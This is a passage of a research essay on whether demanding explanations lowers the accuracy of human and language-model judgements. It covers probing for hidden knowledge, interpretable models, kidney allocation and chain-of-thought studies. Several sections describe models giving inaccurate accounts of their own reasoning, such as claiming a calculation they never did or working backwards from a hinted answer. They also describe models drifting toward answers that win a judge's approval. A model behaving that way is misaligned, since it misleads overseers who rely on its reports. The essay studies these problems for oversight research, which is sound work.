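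The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a forecast, so 0 is perfect and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the accuracy group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. These are about the scores of someone who always gave the true outcome of a yes-or-no question a probability of 63%, 61% or 59%. Differences between individual forecasters were smaller, and the accuracy group's lead over the process group appeared on the later questions. People who were not held accountable for anything did worse, at 0.411, but the researchers had recruited them separately, so that comparison is weak.

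In terms of the earlier calculation, w was 0 for the process group and 0.5 for the mixed group. Giving half the weight to accuracy recovered about three fifths of what the process group had lost. That is encouraging, but the loss may not have come from switching. The raters never saw the probabilities, so nobody could gain by picking a more believable number, although a forecaster might still have preferred one that was easier to write about. The groups also received different feedback, since the accuracy group got a score each time a question closed, while the process group learned the outcomes but didn't get its accuracy scores until the end of the season.

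Readers changed their own forecast after reading 10.6% of the explanations from the process group and 8.2% of those from the accuracy group. When they did, they usually became more accurate, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. The process group was therefore better at passing on what it knew, even though its own forecasts were worse. That might be an acceptable trade for an overseer who only needs good arguments, but it is a poor one for an overseer who is going to use the forecast.

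Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered a general explanation in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved to produce persuasive arguments and to evaluate other people's. Someone reasoning alone will therefore drift towards decisions that are easy to justify, which need not be better. Their evidence includes the jam study and Simonson's experiments.

On the same theory, argument between people who disagree should work well, because they judge each other's reasons more strictly than their own. In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, only 9% of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, while about three quarters of small groups did. But most people accept the puzzle's solution once someone explains it, and witnesses arguing about a face would have no solution of that kind to settle their disagreement.

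### When intuition deserves less credit

Some of the evidence for trusting intuition has not replicated. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people facts about four fictional cars, one at a time and in random order. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who thought about the choice, which is no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that unconscious thought handles complex decisions better. According to The MIT Press Reader, many laboratories could not repeat the result, and in an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. These findings undermine the advice to stop thinking about a complex choice, but they are less relevant to the effect of having to give reasons, because the people who thought about the cars did not have to justify their choice to anyone.

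Newell and Shanks conclude more broadly that there is little good evidence of any unconscious influence on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014), replying to an earlier article by Newell and Shanks, accept that poor measures of awareness have weakened much of the evidence. But they think the article understates the evidence that remains, and that the way minds are organised makes it likely that people sometimes know things they cannot report.

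For years, chick sexing was the standard example of a skill nobody could explain. After long practice, experts can sort a thousand day-old chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed an experienced sexer and wrote short instructions on where to look and how to tell whether the shape there was convex rather than concave or flat. Novices judging 18 photographs improved from 60.5% to 84%, about as well as experts did on the same pictures. Judging photographs is much easier than sorting live chicks at full speed, so the instructions did not replace the whole skill. But the central cue had only gone unsaid, in Collins's sense. Fifteen minutes of training had a similar effect on the ophthalmologists.

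In 2009, Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the intuitions of firefighters, worked together on the question of when to trust intuition. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable links between observable cues and later outcomes, and people must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. People's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. Chess players and experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally don't.

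One of their examples is a study of nurses in intensive care units for newborns. The nurses could often tell that a baby had an infection before blood tests showed it. At first they could not explain how, but when researchers took them through particular cases in detail, they named cues, including some not in the medical literature. A judge can apply Kahneman and Klein's conditions without an argument about the particular baby, knowing only that signs of infection are fairly regular and that the nurses regularly find out whether they were right. If nobody ever learns the answer to a question, the second condition fails, and a confident hunch without reasons deserves little weight unless the person has learned from similar questions whose answers they did find out.

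### Which tasks suffer

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had participants make judgements from several cues. In the simple tasks each cue added or subtracted its own amount, and in the complex ones a cue's effect depended on the others. Holding participants accountable for their process rather than their results improved judgement in the simple tasks but not in the complex ones. The researchers argue that having to account for a process helps people work out what each cue is worth. When cues interact, comparing a case with remembered ones is more useful, and accountability for the process did not make people better at that.

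Asking for explanations often helps. In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 comparisons between people who worked in silence and people who spoke as they worked. Performance improved on average when people described or explained their thoughts, but didn't change when they simply voiced them.

Giving reasons is most likely to harm judgement when the judgement rests on many small cues that are hard to name, as with faces and jams, and less useful features are easy to mention. Reasons help when someone can check the steps of a solution, as with the card puzzle, or when a judgement breaks down into separate cues that people would otherwise weigh carelessly. They also help when people have not had the feedback they need to build a trustworthy intuition. Researchers have since tried some of the same task types on language models. They can run the same model with and without the demand for reasons,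 which is impossible with a witness because a person who has described a robber cannot forget doing so.

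## What language models know but do not state

The first condition for an articulation penalty is that a model's knowledge exceeds what it can argue for. Most experiments on language models test this only indirectly. Some compare a model's answers with the information in its activations, and others compare its stated reasons with the computation that produced its answer.

### Ranking answers from the inside

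*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Each answer to a question gets a score, and K is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the probabilities of the words a model outputs, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by more than chance would explain.

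The team tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' makers and musicians' record labels. Each model answered each question about 1,000 times, and another language model graded the answers. When the reference answer never came up, the team added it to the model's answers by hand. They tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For the internal score, they trained a probe on about 2,000 other questions.

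One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma's scores for six answers were as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
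| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of generating an answer ranks three of them correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight.

Across all questions, K averaged 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. This gap is relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. It does not mean that models hide 40% of what they know. The probe did better for every model and every type of question, but the average gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because its "True" score was much better than its other external scores, so it could recognise many answers that it was unlikely to produce.

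For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer, even though the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 attempts. In some of these cases, the model may have given the same answer in different words. Excluding questions where the model gave a correct answer in any wording lowered the figure to 7.2%.

It is doubtful that all of this counts as belief. K depends only on the order of the answers, and in the bus example the probe gave "Volvo Buses" slightly less than an even chance of being correct. The practical gain was also modest. When the models picked the likeliest word at each step, they answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. The figure would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among them, so most of the potential gain depended on answers the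 models almost never produced.

### A threshold in the wrong place

A model can also fail to state what it has worked out simply because it gives the same answer to every question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether conclusions followed from sets of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid and half contained a single edit that made them invalid, but the model answered yes to all of them.

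A probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument absent from its training. The model's own output was nearly as informative. Villuri and colleagues subtracted its score for "no" from its score for "yes", and this difference gave an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too, so the model always answered yes. Raising the threshold for a yes from zero to a single fitted value increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The bias towards yes was present before the model had any training on human preferences, so a reward for pleasing answers did not cause it.

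A bad threshold cannot explain the 40% gap, because K compares answers to the same question, and moving a threshold does not change their order. In the bus example, Gemma favored "True" for four answers, two of them wrong, much like the small model that answered yes to everything. But no threshold could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones, because "BMW Group" tied with "Volvo Buses" and "BMW" scored higher than "Volvo".

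The result makes it doubtful that a gap of this size exists on other tasks. The probe's AUC was about 9% higher than the output score's for the smallest model, but only 1% higher for a model with 8 billion parameters. The difference from Gekhman and colleagues' result may come from the task. They asked models to recall obscure facts, whereas here the premises contained everything needed to judge a conclusion. A debate about a long document or a proof is closer to the logic task, although the logic problems were artificial.

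Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. The answers in the bus example are short names with few such features, but a full company name might still look more like a reference answer than "BMW engines" does. Training a classifier on the wording of the answers alone would show how well wording predicts correctness there.

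### Knowledge or difficulty

Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only have learned to recognise hard questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests this by predicting each model's success from its own activations and from those of other models reading the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

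However, on about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong. Activations that showed whether one model would answer correctly could therefore also predict whether the other would. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's did, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to perfect prediction. In mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage even on this subset of questions.

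Difficulty can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues either, since they only ranked answers to the same question against each other. The comparison between models suggests testing whether a probe on Llama's activations can rank Gemma's answers as well as Gemma's own probe does. If it can, both probes would be finding common knowledge about which answers are plausible. That knowledge might still be hidden, in the sense that Gemma does not act on it, but it would matter less for oversight because a judge model would probably have it too and could prefer the right answer without an argument for it.

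There is also some doubt about whether probes detect truth at all. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined wrong answers that come from a strong association, such as the one between "B58" and "BMW". It reports that models produce these errors by much the same internal process as correct recall, so their activations mainly show whether they are recalling something. Probes may therefore have trouble with the errors that models make most confidently.

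The 40% figure is therefore a sound comparison of one trained probe with three untrained output scores, for small models and four kinds of obscure fact. It is weak evidence about what models believe in general. The gap could widen with a better internal score or narrow with a better way of asking.

### Facts that come back with a hint

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied better ways of asking and included much stronger models in their tests. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted a stored fact as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model might be able to say which club the band Oasis first played in but not which famous band first played at that club.

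Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them without written reasoning and 11–12% with it. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may often be able to state seemingly hidden knowledge when given the right context. Gekhman and colleagues asked each question in only one way, so missing context might account for part of the gap they found. But rephrasing alone made no significant difference in Calderon and colleagues' tests, so a better prompt would probably have to supply some of the surrounding context.

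Giving a language model the first letter of a word can help it name a word it otherwise misses. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models by giving them definitions and asking for the word. One model, given a definition of "unilateralism", answered "isolationism" 21 times. When told that the word began with u, it answered correctly in all 20 further attempts. Of the English words that models had failed to name in 21 attempts, they recovered 11.2% in another 20 attempts without a hint and 61.6% in another 20 with the first letter. The letter may have helped the models retrieve the word, or it may just have narrowed their search for a word that fitted. For other kinds of fact, the models recovered only 2% with the first letter.

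In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. On one set of factual questions, the model got 26.2% right with this filler and 20.6% with no reasoning. It seems to have used the extra time to compute something that it did not write down. Real reasoning helped more, mostly because the model recalled related facts on the way to the answer, which can serve as hints.

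Those related facts need not be evidence for the answer. A model might list other bands from the same city until Oasis comes up, which would help it find the answer but give a judge little reason to accept it. Answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts.

Recalled answers can also be fragile. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, changed the wording, format, context or language of questions that models had already answered correctly. Qwen2.5-7B still answered correctly 84% of the time when its activations for a fact had stayed similar across other such changes, and 66% when they had not. In a debate the context changes with every turn, so a model might stop giving a correct answer even without a good argument against it.

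### Adding 36 and 59

A model that gives the right answer may still misdescribe how it got there. In a well-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a second model that imitates Haiku using simpler parts, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They then followed how these parts affect each other and the answer.

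The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model seems to have memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But they confirmed that it had used the same two routes in this conversation as when it was simply given the sum. They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written. Nobody had written down its own way of calculating, which developed during training because it worked.

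The shoppers who praised the stockings on the right did something similar, but the model gave a good reason. Anyone can follow the carrying method and confirm that the answer is 95, regardless of how the model computed it.

The steps a language model writes down do not always match the ones it carries out internally. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model whose steps did match when it needed the square root of 0.64. When it had to work out the cosine of a large number, which is harder, it claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of one. When they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that would lead to that answer.

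These examples show that such mismatches occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the most instructive cases.

### How well models report on themselves

Most tests of untrained models give poor results. In the word experiments, Xia and colleagues let models say that a word was on the tip of their tongue. Models said this about as often for words they could pick from a list as for words they could not. The count ranged from 4 to 1,468 across fourteen models and depended mostly on who had made the model.

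*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether eight open models could distinguish real changes to their internal computation from sham ones. They barely could, although a probe could find the information in their activations. The paper also cites work by other groups in which models' apparent success came partly from a greater tendency to say yes. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that changing a model's internals did change what it said about its internal state. The ability to report such changes may depend on the model and on what researchers ask it to detect.

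Training can make a model's reports about itself much more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, with each person giving different weights to five features. They then asked the models how much weight each feature had carried. The correlations between the stated weights and those that drove the choices were 0.54 and 0.50, and rose to about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, rates this as the most carefully controlled positive result so far, but notes that it concerns stable habits, not the computation behind any single answer.

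Other results suggest that reporting is a separate skill from deciding. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make decisions long before they learned to describe them faithfully, and the ability to describe them then appeared quite suddenly. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) describes a model trained to report the numerical precision it was running at. The trained model chose the right format from a list in 99.9% of trials, while the original model did no better than chance.

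*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a model can learn to describe its own internal mechanisms, and whether it can do so better than other models can. According to Ashuach and colleagues, the experiments found this advantage.

All this training needs a correct description to compare the model's report with. Researchers know the precision at which they run a model, and they can work out how much weight it gives each factor by observing many of its choices. For a single judgement on a hard question, they usually have no such description. A judge's approval would be a poor substitute because it would favour the explanation that sounds best, such as the school method when a model explains how it adds.

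### Hidden answers and hidden reasons

Some answers are hard to find but easy to defend. Once someone suggests "unilateralism", a judge can compare it with the definition. Argument-based oversight may even help here, because an opponent or critic can propose an answer that the model missed. But if both debaters are copies of the same model, they may both miss it. That would reduce accuracy, but it would not be an articulation penalty.

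Other answers, like the retinal network's verdicts, are easy to give but hard to defend. Recalled facts can be too. Suppose a model does think that Volvo makes the B58, but remembers nothing else about the bus. Its opponent can point out that BMW makes an engine with that name, which is true and sounds relevant. This won't mislead a judge who can look up the answer, but any other judge will be comparing a reason with a bare assertion, and a model rewarded for that judge's approval would benefit from changing its answer to BMW.

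In the addition example, only the model's account of its own method is wrong, which does not harm a judge who can check the sum. An inaccurate account matters more when the reasons make an answer likely without proving it, as in a medical diagnosis or a forecast. There the judge might reasonably rely on the model's track record, but that record comes from the method the model actually uses, so it is little evidence that the method the model describes is reliable.

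The experiments on hidden knowledge mostly concern answers that are hard to find, so they are only indirect evidence for an articulation penalty. A more direct experiment would have a model argue both for the answer its probe ranks highest and for the strongest alternative, and compare a judge's accuracy with the probe's. An articulation penalty might explain the cases where the probe was more accurate. Two lines of research come closer to testing for a penalty, one on models that are better at recognising bad answers than at explaining what is wrong with them, and the other on tasks where writing out the reasoning makes a model's answers worse.

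## The accuracy cost of deciding in terms people can follow

Requiring a system to decide in terms that people can follow may make it less accurate, even when there is no judge to persuade. For example, a hospital might insist that a prediction model use a short list of rules, or a user might ask a chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answers. A loss of accuracy in these cases gives some idea of how far a system's knowledge can exceed what fits into readable rules or sentences, and such an excess is the first condition for an articulation penalty. The loss is not itself an articulation penalty, because neither system gains anything by being convincing.

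### Trees and forests

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, and anyone can follow how it reached its answer. A random forest, which Breiman had invented, takes a vote among many randomly varied trees. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He wrote that simple models are generally not the most accurate, and advised statisticians to choose the accurate model and then study it to learn about the world.

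In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She said that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. In one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use.

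Rudin's general argument starts from Breiman's own observation that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. This is most plausible when the outcome is hard to predict, as with rearrest, because there is then little to learn beyond the obvious pattern. It is less plausible for images, where the raw features are pixels, and three rules about pixels would almost certainly fail to distinguish men's retinas from women's.

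The measured gaps are often modest. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research. Random forests beat the best transparent method by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC, on average. (A gap close to 0.1 would not be trivial, since AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.)

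Some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from choosing the wrong simple model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. On yes-or-no questions, no method was reliably the best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which method would win. Someone who tries only one method may therefore see a loss that another would have avoided. The methods that search for especially compact models also took much longer to train. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the best interpretable method gives up.

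All of this assumes that a simple model is easier to understand. In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues tested that assumption on public policy data by asking people to predict a model's output and identify its most important features. Garouani and colleagues report that Bell's team found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. An organisation could therefore give up accuracy to use a simple model and still not understand it any better than a complex one.

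Whether people can follow a model's decisions depends largely on whether they understand its features. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, had people rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. They kept the five best-rated of the ten most predictive features, and their models remained accurate. The researchers have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help anyone.

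### Kidneys that are hard to place

Unlike studies that report only an average gap, a 2026 study of kidney transplants shows which decisions get worse, because it reports the loss of accuracy separately for easy and difficult cases.

In the United States, officials offer a kidney from a dead donor to patients on a waiting list in a fixed order. The kidney deteriorates while they look for a taker, and in 2023 nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reached a patient. Officials can depart from this order to place a difficult kidney quickly, but that is unfair to the patients they pass over. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, trained models to predict whether a patient would get the kidney within the first 100 offers.

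They set the loss from keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the queue at 1, and the loss from removing an easy-to-place one at 0.5. If p is the probability of early acceptance, keeping a kidney in the queue has an expected loss of 1 − p and removing it has an expected loss of 0.5p. These are equal when p is 2/3, so a kidney should stay in the queue only if p is above 2/3.

The opaque model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of a long series of small trees. The interpretable models were a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest. Each rule had a 99% confidence interval for p, and an interpretable model could decide a case only if its whole interval lay on one side of 2/3. If only one of the two models met this condition, its decision was used. If neither did, or if both did but reached opposite decisions, the case went to XGBoost, which stood in for a human expert.

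The rules resolved 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys. Compared with using XGBoost for every kidney, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 80.2%, and the average cost rose by 9.1%.

| Which rules were confident | Share of kidneys | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with the rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
| Only the decision tree | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
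| Only the forest rules | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | 0.202 | XGBoost decides | none |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 | 9.1% |

The kidneys on which only one model was confident are 14.2% of the total but account for about two thirds of the extra misclassification cost. The decision tree performed especially badly when only it was confident. The published error rates imply that about 57% of those kidneys were accepted early, so removing them all from the queue would have given a cost of about 0.284 per kidney. The tree's rules gave a cost of 0.287, no better than treating all these kidneys alike, while XGBoost could still tell many of them apart.

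A rule that is right about a group can still be wrong about many of its members. One of the tree's rules covers a group of fairly poor kidneys and puts p between 0.499 and 0.663. Because that is below 2/3, all of them leave the queue, even though about half or more would probably have been accepted early. The difficult cases were mostly kidneys of middling quality. The two sets of rules agreed confidently on about 94% of the best kidneys and 95% of the worst, but on only 56% of those scoring between 70 and 85 on a scale where 100 is worst.

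The 9.1% figure depends on how many cases go to XGBoost. If the rules had decided the remaining 6.5%, the increase would probably have been larger. If XGBoost had also decided the 14.2%, the increase would have been about 3%, and rules would still have decided almost 80% of the cases.

These losses in accuracy are also measured against hospitals' past decisions, which may have been wrong. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical research, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of these concern kidneys with a recent injury. Hospitals have tended to refuse such kidneys, but newer studies suggest that they can work well. Doctors have not yet confirmed the proposals. If the proposals are right, reversing the rules would improve decisions but make the model look less accurate on this test. Such mistakes would have been much harder to find in XGBoost.

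### A price that can be proved

The kidney figures come from one dataset. For another task, clustering, mathematicians have worked out how much requiring an explanation can worsen the results on any dataset.

Clustering means dividing data points into k groups, each with a centre. In the version called k-medians, the cost is the sum of the distances from the points to the centres of their groups, where a distance adds up the differences on every feature. The cheapest clustering puts each point with its nearest centre, which can depend on all the features at once. In 2020 Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues called a clustering explainable if a decision tree with k end points produces it and each question compares a single feature with a threshold, such as whether a customer's income is above 30,000. They defined the price of explainability as the largest value, over all datasets, of

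cost of the best explainable clustering ÷ cost of the best clustering of any kind.

In 2023 Gupta, Pittu, Svensson and Yuan proved that for k-medians this price is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)).

That bound is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed datasets on which no such tree gets below about ln k times the optimum. The two bounds are nearly equal for large k, so nobody can improve the upper bound by much.

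The method behind the bound starts with the best centres and draws thresholds at random, keeping only those that separate centres not yet separated, until every centre has its own branch. This adds error only for points that a threshold cuts off from their nearest centre. Points close to their centre are unlikely to be cut off, but any points that are cut off may land in a group far away.

The better-known k-means version measures error by squared distance, so putting a point in a distant group adds much more error. The penalty for using a tree can then grow at least in proportion to k. Makarychev and Shan showed in 2022 that allowing the tree slightly more than k groups reduces this penalty to roughly the square of the logarithm of k. These results are for the worst possible data, and the penalty on a real dataset can be far lower. But they show that the penalty depends heavily on how long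 an explanation may be, which the kidney study did not vary.

### Where writing helps a language model

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. The writing helps the model reach a decision as well as describe it. The network does a limited amount of computation for each word, so it can do longer calculations by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

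Writing out reasoning can make models much more accurate in mathematics. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed Google's PaLM model a few examples of worked solutions, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its first reasoning model, o1, averaged 74% on a difficult mathematics competition where GPT-4o averaged 12%. In programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. But o1 also had extra training, so written reasoning alone does not account for the whole difference.

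Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024) and found that written reasoning mainly helped with mathematics, logic and manipulating symbols. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without it. They also tested models on an exam covering dozens of subjects, where up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

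### Where writing hurts

Writing out the reasoning makes little difference on many tasks and lowers accuracy on a few. To find tasks where it lowers accuracy, Ryan Liu and colleagues started from experiments in which thinking aloud had harmed people's judgement (*Mind Your Step (by Step)*, 2024). *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) summarises the three tasks on which models also did worse when they wrote out their reasoning.

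In the first task, Reber's, models judged whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36 percentage points lower than GPT-4o. The two models differ in other ways, but GPT-4o also did worse when Liu and colleagues asked it to reason first. In the second task, models had to recognise a face among others that fitted much the same description, so a description was little help. In the third, they had to learn labels for a list of items, and the labels mostly followed a simple pattern but had exceptions. When GPT-4o reasoned, it needed more than four times as many passes through the list to learn every label, because it kept looking for a general rule when it could have memorised the items.

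Liu and colleagues also tested models on three other tasks where deliberation harms people, and the results were mixed. They suggest that models lack some of the human limits that cause the harm, such as a small working memory. So the psychology of verbal reasoning can help identify tasks where deliberation might harm models, but it doesn't reliably predict them.

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a loss of accuracy across a broader set of tasks. In each task, the model sees several inputs with their outputs, such as lists of numbers before and after a transformation, and must give the output for a new input. Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answers were correct about 30% of the time and answers with written reasoning about 25%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. More elaborate reasoning methods were even less accurate.

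One cause was the distance between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, their accuracy generally fell as that text got longer. Moving the reasoning before the examples recovered much of the loss, but not all. On two datasets, models did better after meaningless text than after their own reasoning, so the content of their reasoning must also have lowered accuracy.

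To find out what was wrong with the reasoning, Zheng and colleagues separated finding a rule from applying it. Models were worse at finding the rule. On one dataset, in which commands in an invented language stand for sequences of symbols, models that reasoned answered 16.7% of the questions correctly, but they could both find the rule and apply the true one on only 5.3% of them. Explicit reasoning can therefore account for less than a third of their correct answers.

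Zheng and colleagues attribute the others to implicit inference, in which the model picks up the pattern without stating it. They counted implicit inference as successful when the same model also answered the question correctly without reasoning. Among correct answers with reasoning, the stated rule was wrong and the direct answer right 3.6 times as often as the reverse on this dataset, and 7.5 times as often on the lists of numbers. Comparing answers doesn't reveal the computation inside the model, but the result suggests that a judge who checked the stated rules carefully would have rejected many correct answers.

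Every problem had a rule that a person could write down, so inexpressible knowledge does not explain the models' failures. The models could use a pattern before they could state it, much like the chick sexers before anyone wrote instructions for them. A model that is better at finding rules might lose no accuracy when it has to decide in terms people can follow.

### Whether newer models still lose accuracy

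There is evidence that better models close this gap. Zheng and colleagues tested three early reasoning models on three datasets. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.8% on average, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, scored 26.5% when answering directly. The other two reasoning models did worse than every model that answered directly. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on visual puzzles like those in ARC, one of the nine datasets in the main experiment. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which weakens the comparison, but long written reasoning clearly did not stop o3 from finding such patterns.

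The best tests switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) did this with simple questions about letters. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% of the time with it. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on the easier tasks. Qwen's loss more likely came from mistakes in writing out the check than from tacit knowledge it couldn't articulate, since the way to check a palindrome is easy to state.

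Results on common-sense questions are similarly mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that longer reasoning helped models recognize what a speaker really meant, but made them less accurate on some trick questions and simple physics questions, where they sometimes reasoned their way from a correct first answer to a wrong one.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked whether reasoning weakens a model's learned associations in general. The models labeled words such as "salary" and "wedding" with a man's or a woman's name. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 without reasoning and 0.18 with it. OpenAI's models showed a similar drop, although that comparison used two different models. Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

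Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning had no significant effect on these associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning may have brought the answers about social groups closer to values that developers had trained into the models. If so, this looks like a clearer case of switching to a defensible answer than anything in the grammar or face experiments. The test has no correct answers, though, so the change is not a loss of accuracy, and many people would call it an improvement.

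### Too much reasoning, or a harder question

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning at first and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites one explanation, that each extra step adds another chance of error, so the best length is shorter for more capable models. It also cites a finding that wrong answers used 225% more text than right ones.

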